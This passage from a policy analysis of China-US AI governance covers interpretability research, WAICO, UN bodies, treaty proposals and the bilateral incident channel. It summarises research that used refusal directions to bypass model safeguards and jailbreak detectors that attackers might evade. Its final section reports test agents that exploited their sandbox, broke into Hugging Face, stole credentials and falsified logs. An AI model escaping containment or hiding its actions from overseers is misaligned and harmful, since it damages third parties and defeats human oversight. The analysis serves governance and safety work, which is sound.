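The first study qualifies the refusal experiment. Researchers at the City University of Hong Kong, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft treated safety behaviour as a set of directions in activation space. They found one dominant direction for refusal and several smaller ones related to features such as tone and role-play, then used these findings to bypass the model's safeguards. An alarm that monitored only the dominant direction could therefore miss an attack that used the smaller ones, for instance by presenting a request as part of a fictional scene.

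Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University studied models that accept both images and text. They found that certain attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input the model draws on at each step, respond to unsafe prompts. They used those heads to build a simple detector that flags malicious input before the model answers. The detector cut the success rate of attacks from 80 per cent to under 5 per cent, and the model remained useful for normal prompts. However, attackers who know about the detector might design prompts to avoid it.

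In the third paper, researchers mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai AI Lab tried to stop attackers who lead a model towards a forbidden answer over several turns of conversation. The researchers trained the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and safe behaviour clearly separate. They report stronger defences, little loss of general ability and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

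All three papers are about getting models to refuse bad requests, which helps prevent misuse and is also what China's content rules reward. None of them tests whether a model is concealing a goal from its developer. The researchers reported the results themselves, and two of the three papers were preprints when Concordia AI described them. The 2026 article by Zhang Runchi and colleagues instead proposes a way to identify explainability risks in finance, combining measures of transparency with checks for bias, legal compliance and security. It also recommends audits and clearer liability. It is closer to what a regulator could use, but it contains no experiment on a model.

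### Western proposals

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the best-known Western case for interpretability in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that it was unacceptable not to understand how such powerful AI systems work, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. As early evidence, he described an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

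Amodei wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He also supported chip controls on China, partly because he thought a lead of a year or two would give democracies time to improve interpretability before building much more powerful systems. These controls are very unlikely to appeal to Beijing, and a Chinese laboratory short of chips has less computing power for both safety research and training.

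The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 justifies interpretability research in terms that a CICIR analyst might also use. It says that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and national security. It recommends a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with two civilian bodies. The plan is more specific than the Chinese documents about who should do the work, but it sets no deadline for results and does not require companies to use them.

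The European Union regulates explainability in the narrower sense. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. People affected by certain decisions can ask what role the system played. Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. Developers of general-purpose models must supply technical documentation, but the Act doesn't require them to analyse activations. European and Chinese law are fairly close on this point.

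Chinese experts helped write the Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in May 2026. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Two CAICT researchers and employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group also contributed. They all took part as individuals. Nobody on the list of contributors gives the CAC, TC260 or CICIR as an affiliation, and nobody on it is from the US government. The document is therefore good evidence of agreement among scientists, including some whom Chinese officials consult, but it does not commit either government.

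### Is the science ready for regulation?

The case against requiring interpretability is that a regulator would be enforcing methods that may not work. The Singapore Consensus gives this view considerable support. It says it is unclear how much unique practical value the techniques have, or whether they do better than simpler ones, including tests that treat the model as a black box. Its priorities for policymakers on loss of control include better evaluations and keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, but not research on the model's internal mechanisms.

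Research on refusal shows how quickly a standard could become outdated. Arditi and colleagues published their finding of a single refusal direction in 2024, and by February 2025 the team from Hong Kong and Harbin had found other directions that mattered. A Chinese standard written between those dates might have required developers to monitor one direction and given them false confidence about the rest.

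On the other side, some developers already use partial tools. The Singapore Consensus reports that they supplement alignment tests with interpretability and monitor models' internal activity at runtime. It cites Kramár and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, who build probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect misuse of Gemini. They found that earlier probes often failed when inputs became much longer, and redesigned them. Their work supports both sides, since the probes were good enough to use in a product, but a certificate based on short tests would have missed the earlier versions' weakness.

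Auditors can benefit from such tools without a complete theory of the model. If a probe suggests that a model recognises a test, the auditor can treat a good score with more suspicion and design a better test. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the probe may have missed something. Regulators could therefore reasonably ask developers to report which internal checks they ran and what they found, as Amodei proposed. Requiring a clean result for approval would be premature and would give companies a reason to choose checks that find nothing.

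China is well placed to try the reporting approach. The CAC could ask for these results when a company registers a public AI service. Chinese companies' preference for open-weight models would also help, because outside researchers can download a model, examine its activations and repeat the developer's checks. With a closed model, they usually have to rely on the company's account.

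## A United Nations institution and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can ask a Chinese company for the results of its safety checks, but Chinese and American officials have no such power over developers in each other's countries. Since 2023 China has said that governments should discuss an AI institution under the United Nations. By November 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI, and China had founded a separate intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Going by official accounts of their mandates, none of these bodies can inspect a developer or stop a dangerous model.

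### What Chinese authors want an institution to do

An international body could assess the science, set standards, verify that developers keep their promises, help poorer countries build capacity, or punish violations. Chinese official texts favour capacity-building and are vague about the other functions. The Global AI Governance Initiative supports discussions about an institution without describing its powers, and the CICIR essay of 2024 also supports such discussions. Chinese diplomats can therefore promote the idea to other governments without agreeing to foreign inspections of Chinese data centres.

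Some Chinese scientists have asked for much more. In September 2024 they met Western colleagues in Venice and issued a joint statement, whose signatories included the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. It proposed an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that countries adopt minimum precautions, including registering models and setting "tripwires", warning signs that oblige a developer to act. Over time the body could also set standards for verification. The signatories signed as individuals, and the Chinese government has not adopted the plan.

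Two expert reports for the World Internet Conference come closer to official thinking. The 2025 report proposed joint restrictions on AI in sensitive weapons fields. The cooperation chapter of the 2026 report, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, proposes no such restrictions, though it names biosecurity as one of the fields where countries could start cooperating. Elsewhere the report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the option of a shutdown.

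Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute on AI safety, led the 2026 report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from CAICT, Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and several foreign organisations. The report says it does not represent the position of any institution or country, but it shows what a group with many state-linked members was willing to publish.

The most developed part of the report is its three-level plan for verification. If a company promised to test each new model for help with pathogens before release, reviewers would first examine the company's commitments and compliance records. Evaluators would then test how the model behaves. The third level might use hardware attestation, in which a chip provides cryptographic evidence of the software it is running, to confirm that the company's servers are running the model that passed. The report only proposes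 to "explore" such technical methods.

The plan has no international penalty for a company that fails an evaluation. Enforcement would be left to national governments, which could take the results into account when they restrict a model's deployment or decide what to buy. The report also advises evaluators to compare methods and run joint tests before they consider accepting each other's results. This order is sensible because the same model can look safe in one test and dangerous in another.

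The authors also looked at how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, using public information up to August 2026.

| Capacity | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Taking part in international mechanisms and sharing test methods | 14 of 24 |
| Notifying others of cross-border risks and holding joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
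| Controlling deployment and limiting what systems may do | 5 of 24 |

Countries apparently attend international meetings more reliably than they warn one another of incidents. The figures probably miss some confidential arrangements and may not apply to countries outside the sample. Still, they suggest that a working system for reporting incidents would add more than another forum for discussion.

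The report does not give that job to the United Nations. It says the UN can continue its work on capacity-building and dialogue, while international organisations in general help with standards, cross-border reporting and joint exercises. It notes the founding of WAICO, but its chapter on cooperation does not mention the organisation.

### The comparison with nuclear control

Some Western proposals are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries that have agreed to its safeguards declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals, cameras and samples. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its obligations, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council. The system does not always work. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, three years after the board referred it to the Council.

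In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something similar for AI. Projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea of such an agency the same year.

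The comparison has technical weaknesses. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough to make a bomb, but there is no comparable unit for dangerous capability in an AI model. A thief can also copy a model's weights without removing the original, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. The same model may also be useful to both hospitals and hackers, whereas weapons-grade uranium has few civilian uses.

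There is also a political objection that is particularly awkward for China. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and requires its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. An equivalent treaty for AI might let a few countries keep the most capable systems and forbid the rest to build them. The 2023 Initiative promises all countries equal rights to develop AI and opposes technological monopolies. Beijing could hardly defend such a permanent division to the developing countries whose support it wants.

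The 2026 World Internet Conference report largely avoids the nuclear approach. It defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for training compute or parameter count, so inspectors would have no quantity to measure. It does not cover military AI. For emergency response, it draws on public health instead, citing an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization and several countries practised sharing information and moving staff during an outbreak. For incident reports, it draws on a common format from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

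Public health is a good model for a problem that spreads, such as a jailbreak that works on many chatbots or a flaw in widely used agent software, because most companies would want a warning. It is a poorer model for dealing with a developer that hides a dangerous training run. Voluntary reporting works only if those with something to report are willing to report it, whereas nuclear safeguards are designed for participants who may cheat.

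The hardware part of the nuclear analogy does hold up. The chips used for large training runs are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a big data centre needs a great deal of electricity. Proposals for strict international control of AI therefore usually start with hardware.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN chose a more modest approach than the IAEA's. In October 2023, Guterres set up an advisory body on AI. Its members served in a personal capacity and included Zeng Yi and the Chinese law professor Zhang Linghan. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, among other measures. It did not recommend an agency with verification and enforcement powers, though it accepted that governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

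Governments endorsed the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly settled the details in Resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any one country. Their main task is to write an annual report that brings together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. The report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may tell governments what the evidence shows but not which policy to choose. The mandate covers only non-military AI and does not let the panel enter a laboratory or demand a company's test results.

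In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American diplomats argued that the UN was exceeding its role. The two Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing specialist who founded Alibaba Cloud. The panel also has two American members, despite the US vote against the appointments.

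The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. Neither makes binding decisions. The Dialogue gives governments and other participants a place to compare policies, and the panel gives them shared evidence to discuss. This helps when countries disagree about facts, but does little when a government accepts that a model is dangerous and still lets the developer release it.

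These arrangements give China much of what it officially asked for in 2023: a forum under the UN, wide participation and respect for national differences. But they leave out most of what the scientists in Venice wanted. If the panel's evidence alarmed a government, it would still have to regulate its own companies and negotiate with other governments outside these arrangements.

### From proposal to agreement in Shanghai

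China proposed WAICO ten months after the UN advisory body published its final report, and before the UN had settled the details of its panel. Premier Li Qiang announced the plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the same day the conference published its Global AI Governance Action Plan. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) presents the organisation as a way to support open, inclusive and equitable development and governance. Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea.

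The preparations attracted little visible commitment from other countries. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China was stepping up its efforts and inviting all parties to join in June 2026, when officials in Beijing held a press conference on a white paper about global governance. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that no country had formally announced its membership before the day of the signing.

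Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Thirteen of the countries are in Asia, counting Russia, and ten are in Africa. The others are Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026) ("More countries sign the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization"). They were Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

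By 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was referring to 38 founding members, according to the Shanghai business news outlet Yicai (2026). Beijing evidently counts at least some later signatories as founders. Signatories that still have to approve the agreement at home are not yet members. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, and Guo said China was the first country to do so.

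Russia has also accepted the agreement. Tatar-inform (2026), a Russian news agency, reports that the government told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the official copy of the treaty and records who has joined. The Russian business site Klerk.ru (2026) says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two. In any case, Guo's remarks in November show that China was still working to make WAICO a functioning organisation.

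### WAICO's functions and its position on safety

According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), the agreement creates a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO. The first is to help countries build AI capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges. The second is to match countries that need AI products or expertise with those that can supply them, and to encourage open-source projects. The third is to support the UN's goals for development and digital cooperation.

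China has already promised some resources. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from a Tsinghua University centre, highlights 5,000 training places for developing countries. According to an AI-generated summary from Caixin Global (2026), China will provide these places over five years, set up AI application centres with regional groups such as ASEAN and the African Union, and bring its "Mazu" weather-warning system to 30 countries. Such projects could do a lot of good, and a country with few AI specialists may well need them more than it needs a laboratory for testing frontier AI.

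Safety is part of the agreement but only a small part of the plans for carrying it out. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says that WAICO aims to keep AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body for post-Soviet states, lists promoting safe AI after international cooperation and wider access to the technology. None of these accounts mentions model testing, a duty to report incidents or a penalty for unsafe conduct.

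China asked for more in the chair's statement from the same occasion, the Shanghai conference of July 2026. The statement, cited in the World Internet Conference report, called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with "necessary international crisis-management mechanisms". WAICO would be an obvious place to build such mechanisms, and its Council could start a working group without a new treaty. But in the November statement, Guo named practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South as the organisation's focus and did not mention crisis management.

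WAICO's membership would limit its work on safety even if the Council wanted to do more. Six of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference's study are among the 37 WAICO signatories that SESEC names: China, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa, Vietnam and Ethiopia. SESEC's list includes none of the study's 13 high-income countries, the group with the strongest foundations in safety research and evaluation. WAICO also does not include the United States, where most of China's main competitors in frontier AI are based. If WAICO did send inspectors to the developers of the most capable models, nearly all the developers it could inspect would be companies from China, its host country.

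### A separate organisation and the primacy of the UN

Although Beijing says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, it decided to found WAICO as an independent organisation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry calls WAICO an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is not a UN specialised agency like the World Health Organization, and Caixin Global's summary says it operates outside the UN system.

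In China's account, WAICO supplements the UN. It can pay for training and run technical projects while the UN panel studies the evidence and the Global Dialogue brings governments together. Klerk.ru describes the UN as WAICO's central platform for cooperation. China can also point to Guterres, who attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He told the Shanghai conference that every nation needed a seat at the table. His presence made it harder to portray WAICO as an attack on the UN, but neither it nor his speech created a legal relationship between the two bodies.

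An independent WAICO could still have close ties with the UN. The IAEA is a separate organisation, but it must report to the UN and has an agreement governing their relations. WAICO could negotiate a similar arrangement, publish its work through the UN and coordinate projects with the UN's network for AI capacity-building. This would make China's description of the organisation much easier to accept.

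Critics such as SESEC see WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to build "an alternative governance architecture" instead of accepting existing rules. SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road Initiative and points out that most members have limited technical capabilities. A ministry that trains its staff in China, buys Chinese equipment and builds on Chinese open models may end up using Chinese standards even if no treaty requires it to. SESEC leaves open whether this will happen or whether members will have real influence.

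The concern is reasonable, but a similar process has long favoured American and European companies. Countries adopt the standards that come with the products they can afford. For many WAICO members, the alternative to Chinese help may be an expensive American service or nothing. The Initiative's complaint that these countries are excluded from other forums also has some basis. Members can belong to more than one group, as Kenya does, having signed the WAICO agreement while being a member of the Western-led network of AI safety institutes.

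The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another institution founded by China, opened in Beijing in 2016 with Britain, France and Germany among its members, although the United States had discouraged its allies from joining. Membership gave European governments votes and let them press for ordinary banking standards. WAICO has attracted no member of the G7 group of rich democracies, so its smaller members may have less help if they want to challenge the host. Who runs the Secretariat, who pays for it and how the Council votes will be better evidence of WAICO's independence than the language of its launch.

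WAICO also suits China for reasons that have little to do with the UN's weaknesses. China could propose the organisation, host it, recruit members one at a time and choose an agenda that most of them like, whereas at the UN it must bargain with the United States and its allies. Under the resulting policy, the UN provides legitimacy and discussion while China keeps strong influence over the practical work. This is consistent with UN primacy in a loose sense, but not if primacy means that the UN makes the decisions.

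### Western designs

Western governments also have an organisation outside the UN. In November 2024 the United States convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes with Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China is not a member. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which reflects Washington's declining enthusiasm for the word "safety".

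The network's members test AI systems, which WAICO does not do. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise on testing agents, and in February 2026 they agreed on some practices for automated evaluations, as the World Internet Conference report notes. Such tests can show, for instance, whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in another language. But the network cannot order a company to submit a model or delay its release. And because the network excludes China, Chinese regulators have no reason to trust its results.

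Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would check whether each country's regulation of AI meets a common standard, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. National regulators would still deal with the companies. Members would refuse to import products that contain AI from countries that fail the audit, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips.

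China might find this easier to accept than foreign inspections of its laboratories, because the CAC would remain in charge at home. It would be much less likely to accept the trade penalties. They would resemble the "exclusive groups" and "coercive measures" that the 2023 Initiative condemns, even if members applied them only to countries with bad regulation. American chip controls have made Chinese officials suspicious of any arrangement in which access to hardware depends on foreign approval.

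The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a far stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and stop research that would make superintelligence easier to build. They would also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors can watch.

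The limit on chips is so low because the number of chips determines how quickly a developer could reach 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 per cent of that during training. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and need about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach 10²⁴. With 16,000 chips, it would take less than two days. A small hidden cluster would therefore be unlikely to cross the limit quickly, and a large one would be hard to hide because of its size and power use.

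The treaty would require major sacrifices from both countries. The largest Chinese training run that ChinaTalk identified used about twenty times the computing power that MIRI's limit allows. Better algorithms might let developers build dangerous systems with less computing power, so MIRI also wants to restrict research. Research restrictions are much harder to verify, because a researcher can work out an idea on an ordinary computer. The draft allows sanctions against countries that refuse to comply, escalating to sabotage or military force as a last resort.

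| Body or proposal | Who joins | What it verifies | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | Nothing; it assesses existing research | Nothing |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, with other participants | Nothing | Nothing |
| WAICO | Any state; 38 signatories by November 2026 | No verification role in official accounts | No penalties in official accounts |
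| World Internet Conference plan, 2026 | Governments, companies and evaluators, by choice | Safety commitments, model behaviour and possibly hardware | Only what national governments decide |
| International network of institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its launch | Members test models together to improve their methods | Nothing |
| Certification plan, 2023 | Countries that regulate AI | Whether national regulation meets a common standard | Trade limits on countries that fail |
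| OpenAI founders' IAEA-style plan, 2023 | Projects above a capability or computing threshold | Compliance with safety and security standards | Restrictions on deployment |
| MIRI treaty, 2025 | A coalition led by the United States and China | Chips, training runs and some research | Sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

The designs at the bottom of the table depend on American consent, and Washington has moved away from giving it. American officials had already rejected central international control of AI in 2025, and the vote on the scientific panel showed that they also objected to a body with no power to control anything. There are serious arguments for caution, since an international authority could be slow, give authoritarian governments a say over what models are allowed to discuss, and expose commercial secrets to rivals. But these arguments apply much more strongly to an agency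 that licenses models than to a panel of 40 scientists who summarise research.

American opposition makes it easy for China to support a UN institution in general terms, since nobody is asking Beijing to accept a strong one. The Chinese government has not endorsed an IAEA for AI or anything like MIRI's treaty. If Washington dropped its opposition, Beijing would have its own reasons to hesitate. Inspectors who counted chips in Chinese data centres would learn how many advanced processors China has and perhaps how it got them, and the United States could use that information to tighten its export controls.

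## The US–China dialogue on AI risk

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risk and to set up a channel for AI incidents. These measures are much smaller than data-centre inspections because neither government is ready to admit foreign inspectors. By late November neither had publicly defined what would count as an incident.

### What each side said it agreed

| Meeting | Chinese account | American account |
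|---|---|---|
| Officials in Geneva, May 2024 | Discussed AI risks and global governance; objected to US restrictions | Discussed AI risks; raised misuse of AI, including by China |
| Leaders in Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Leaders in Beijing, May 2026 | A "constructive exchange" and an agreement to start government talks | Talks to come on "AI protocols" |
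| Leaders in Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The same, but with "super intelligence" in place of "AI" |
| Leaders in Shenzhen, November 2026 | More communication on AI risks; AI should stay under human control | "Joint guardrails", with no details |

The talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024 followed an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping the previous November. Sun (2026) writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that the meeting made AI a standing item in dialogue between the governments. This overstates the result, since the two sides did not meet again on the subject for about two years.

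Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The nuclear commitment was easy to make, because neither government was publicly proposing to let a machine launch missiles, and it is hard to check. It also covers only the final decision, although the people making that decision may depend on AI for their information. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, gave an example in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("World Weekly: a turning point for AI in China and the US?"). Citing CNN, it reported that an American military system mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board when an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that a chatbot had helped write it. CCTV has an interest in embarrassing the Pentagon, but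 the example shows how people can control a decision and still be badly misinformed.

Donald Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. But The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that the leaders did not formalise the dialogue at that point.

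Bessent proposed the alert system on 20 September, when he met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Under the proposal, each country would notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026) noted that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept, and that the talks left out export controls on advanced chips. Later that week in Washington, Trump and Xi approved a channel.

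The two published accounts of the Washington summit match closely, except in what they call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), while China's Foreign Ministry continued to write "AI". Trump ordered his government on 29 September to use "super intelligence" for all AI, so the dialogue is not limited to hypothetical machines far more intelligent than people.

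The channel and the dialogue are separate commitments. The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) found that the White House statement gave no start date for the channel and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what information the governments would exchange. The White House did say that the dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

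### November 2026

It is unclear whether the channel is operating. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society, a former Australian prime minister, told CCTV around the start of October that he understood it had begun. Bessent gave a speech on the dialogue in New York on 10 November, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was operating. He said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He added that they should have no illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

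Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders (APEC). In the Chinese account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. The White House had not issued an account of its own when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the meeting. ("The US received a clear warning from China. Trump responded on Taiwan.")

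The next day, Trump told reporters that the technology may be "too super", so he and Xi were going to "do some joint guardrails". Trump had previously resisted regulation, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. That would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, though "involved" is weaker than "in control". China's brief record of the meeting adds little.

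Officials may never have held the separate round of talks due by November. Press accounts of the summit do not mention one, and Bessent had described the Shenzhen meeting itself as a way to advance the dialogue. The governments could therefore count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If they do, the specialists who would have to compare tests and write definitions may not have started that work. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

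### Liu Chong's proposal

Liu Chong, who directs a centre on science, technology and strategy at the security-linked think tank CICIR, published a proposal for the talks within days of the Washington summit. The South Korean news agency Newspim (2026) published a summary of the proposal on 30 September, based on a report in the *South China Morning Post*.

Liu wants the two countries to start with a common language for AI risk. They would not need to adopt the same industrial policy or share core technology and model parameters. Trust could grow from a shared understanding of new dangers, and a minimum framework for managing them would stay in place even if competition intensified. CICIR's 2024 essay treated falling behind as one of the risks, which made it hard to separate from the others. Liu sets competition aside so that the governments can discuss the other risks.

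Liu rejects a fixed red line because AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. A limit on computing power, for example, becomes outdated as algorithms improve. He prefers a system in which governments adjust their response as the risk changes.

Newspim's summary does not include a scale of responses. The table shows one possible scale, using the example of an AI agent that leaves its test environment.

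| Level | What has happened | Who needs to know | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent breaks rules inside the test | The company's safety staff | Stop the test and keep the logs |
| 2 | It enters an outside system in the same country | The victim and a domestic agency | Cut off access and replace stolen passwords |
| 3 | It enters a system in the other country, or the damage may spread there | The other government's contact point | Share technical details and what is known about intent |
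| 4 | It disrupts a hospital, power grid or military system | Both countries' leaders | Shut down the agent and talk directly |

An incident could move up the scale as investigators learn more. Officials could also move a type of behaviour up the scale when models become more capable, since an agent that probes networks clumsily this year may do it expertly next year.

To use any such scale, the two sides would need to agree on what its terms mean. Liu names three questions they should answer. At what level does an AI system's independent action become dangerous autonomy? Which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident? And when should a developer slow or stop training because the risk has grown? In asking the last question, Liu assumes that stopping will sometimes be right, which goes further than most Chinese official texts do.

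It also weakens Liu's objection to red lines, since the point at which training must stop is a red line, even if officials can move it later. If the line can move, a government that wants to hide an embarrassing incident can argue that the incident belongs one level lower, whereas a breach of a fixed rule is easier to recognise. The Lima statement is a fixed rule, and it suits nuclear weapons because the decision to launch one is a distinct act. Liu's approach is better suited to autonomy and deception, which come in degrees.

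At least one CICIR analyst does use the term "red lines." Li Yan (2026) wrote for the Hong Kong news site HK01 that a multilateral framework could put a ceiling on competition or draw "red lines" for it. This is compatible with Liu's position, because Li was writing about how states compete and Liu about what AI systems do. Li also suggested that China and the United States notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

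Liu mainly asks American companies to take the lead in disclosing information about AI risks. He argues that most of the leading American models are closed, which makes outsiders more worried, and that a few companies should not decide in practice how the world governs AI. He also wants stricter oversight of frontier companies and wants mature safety tools to become public goods that defenders everywhere could use.

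There is a practical reason to ask the Americans first. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said American companies may already have noticed risks that Chinese developers haven't, and that Chinese companies might need to come closer to the American level to see them. But Chinese developers also withhold safety results, and publishing a model's weights does not reveal what went wrong in its tests. Liu would have a stronger case if he asked companies in both countries for the same information.

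### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Zheng Youde describes the intrusion in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026) ("Preventing AI from getting out of control: how China and the US can cooperate"), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The agents exploited weaknesses in their sandbox and its permission system, then obtained credentials for some of Hugging Face's internal systems and read some private data. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part and that they falsified logs to try to hide what they had done.

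The incident happened two months before the governments agreed on a channel. If the channel had already existed, the warnings could have gone roughly as follows. The dates are from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and press accounts of it.

- **11–13 July.** The agents attacked. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, so it had nothing to report.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. American officials could have told Beijing that someone had broken into an important AI platform, but not that the culprit was an AI system under test.
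- **20 July.** OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably done it and moved to contain them. This was the earliest moment for a useful notice.
- **26 August.** OpenAI and outside investigators published their findings. By then a government channel could have added only confidential technical details.

A notice on 20 July could have covered when the attack took place, which systems the agents had entered, whether any were still running, and what they had stolen. Most importantly, American officials could have told Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Zheng recommends separating what has happened from estimates of future risk and from policy choices. This would be a good rule for such a notice, because Beijing could act on the facts without accepting an American view of how dangerous AI is.

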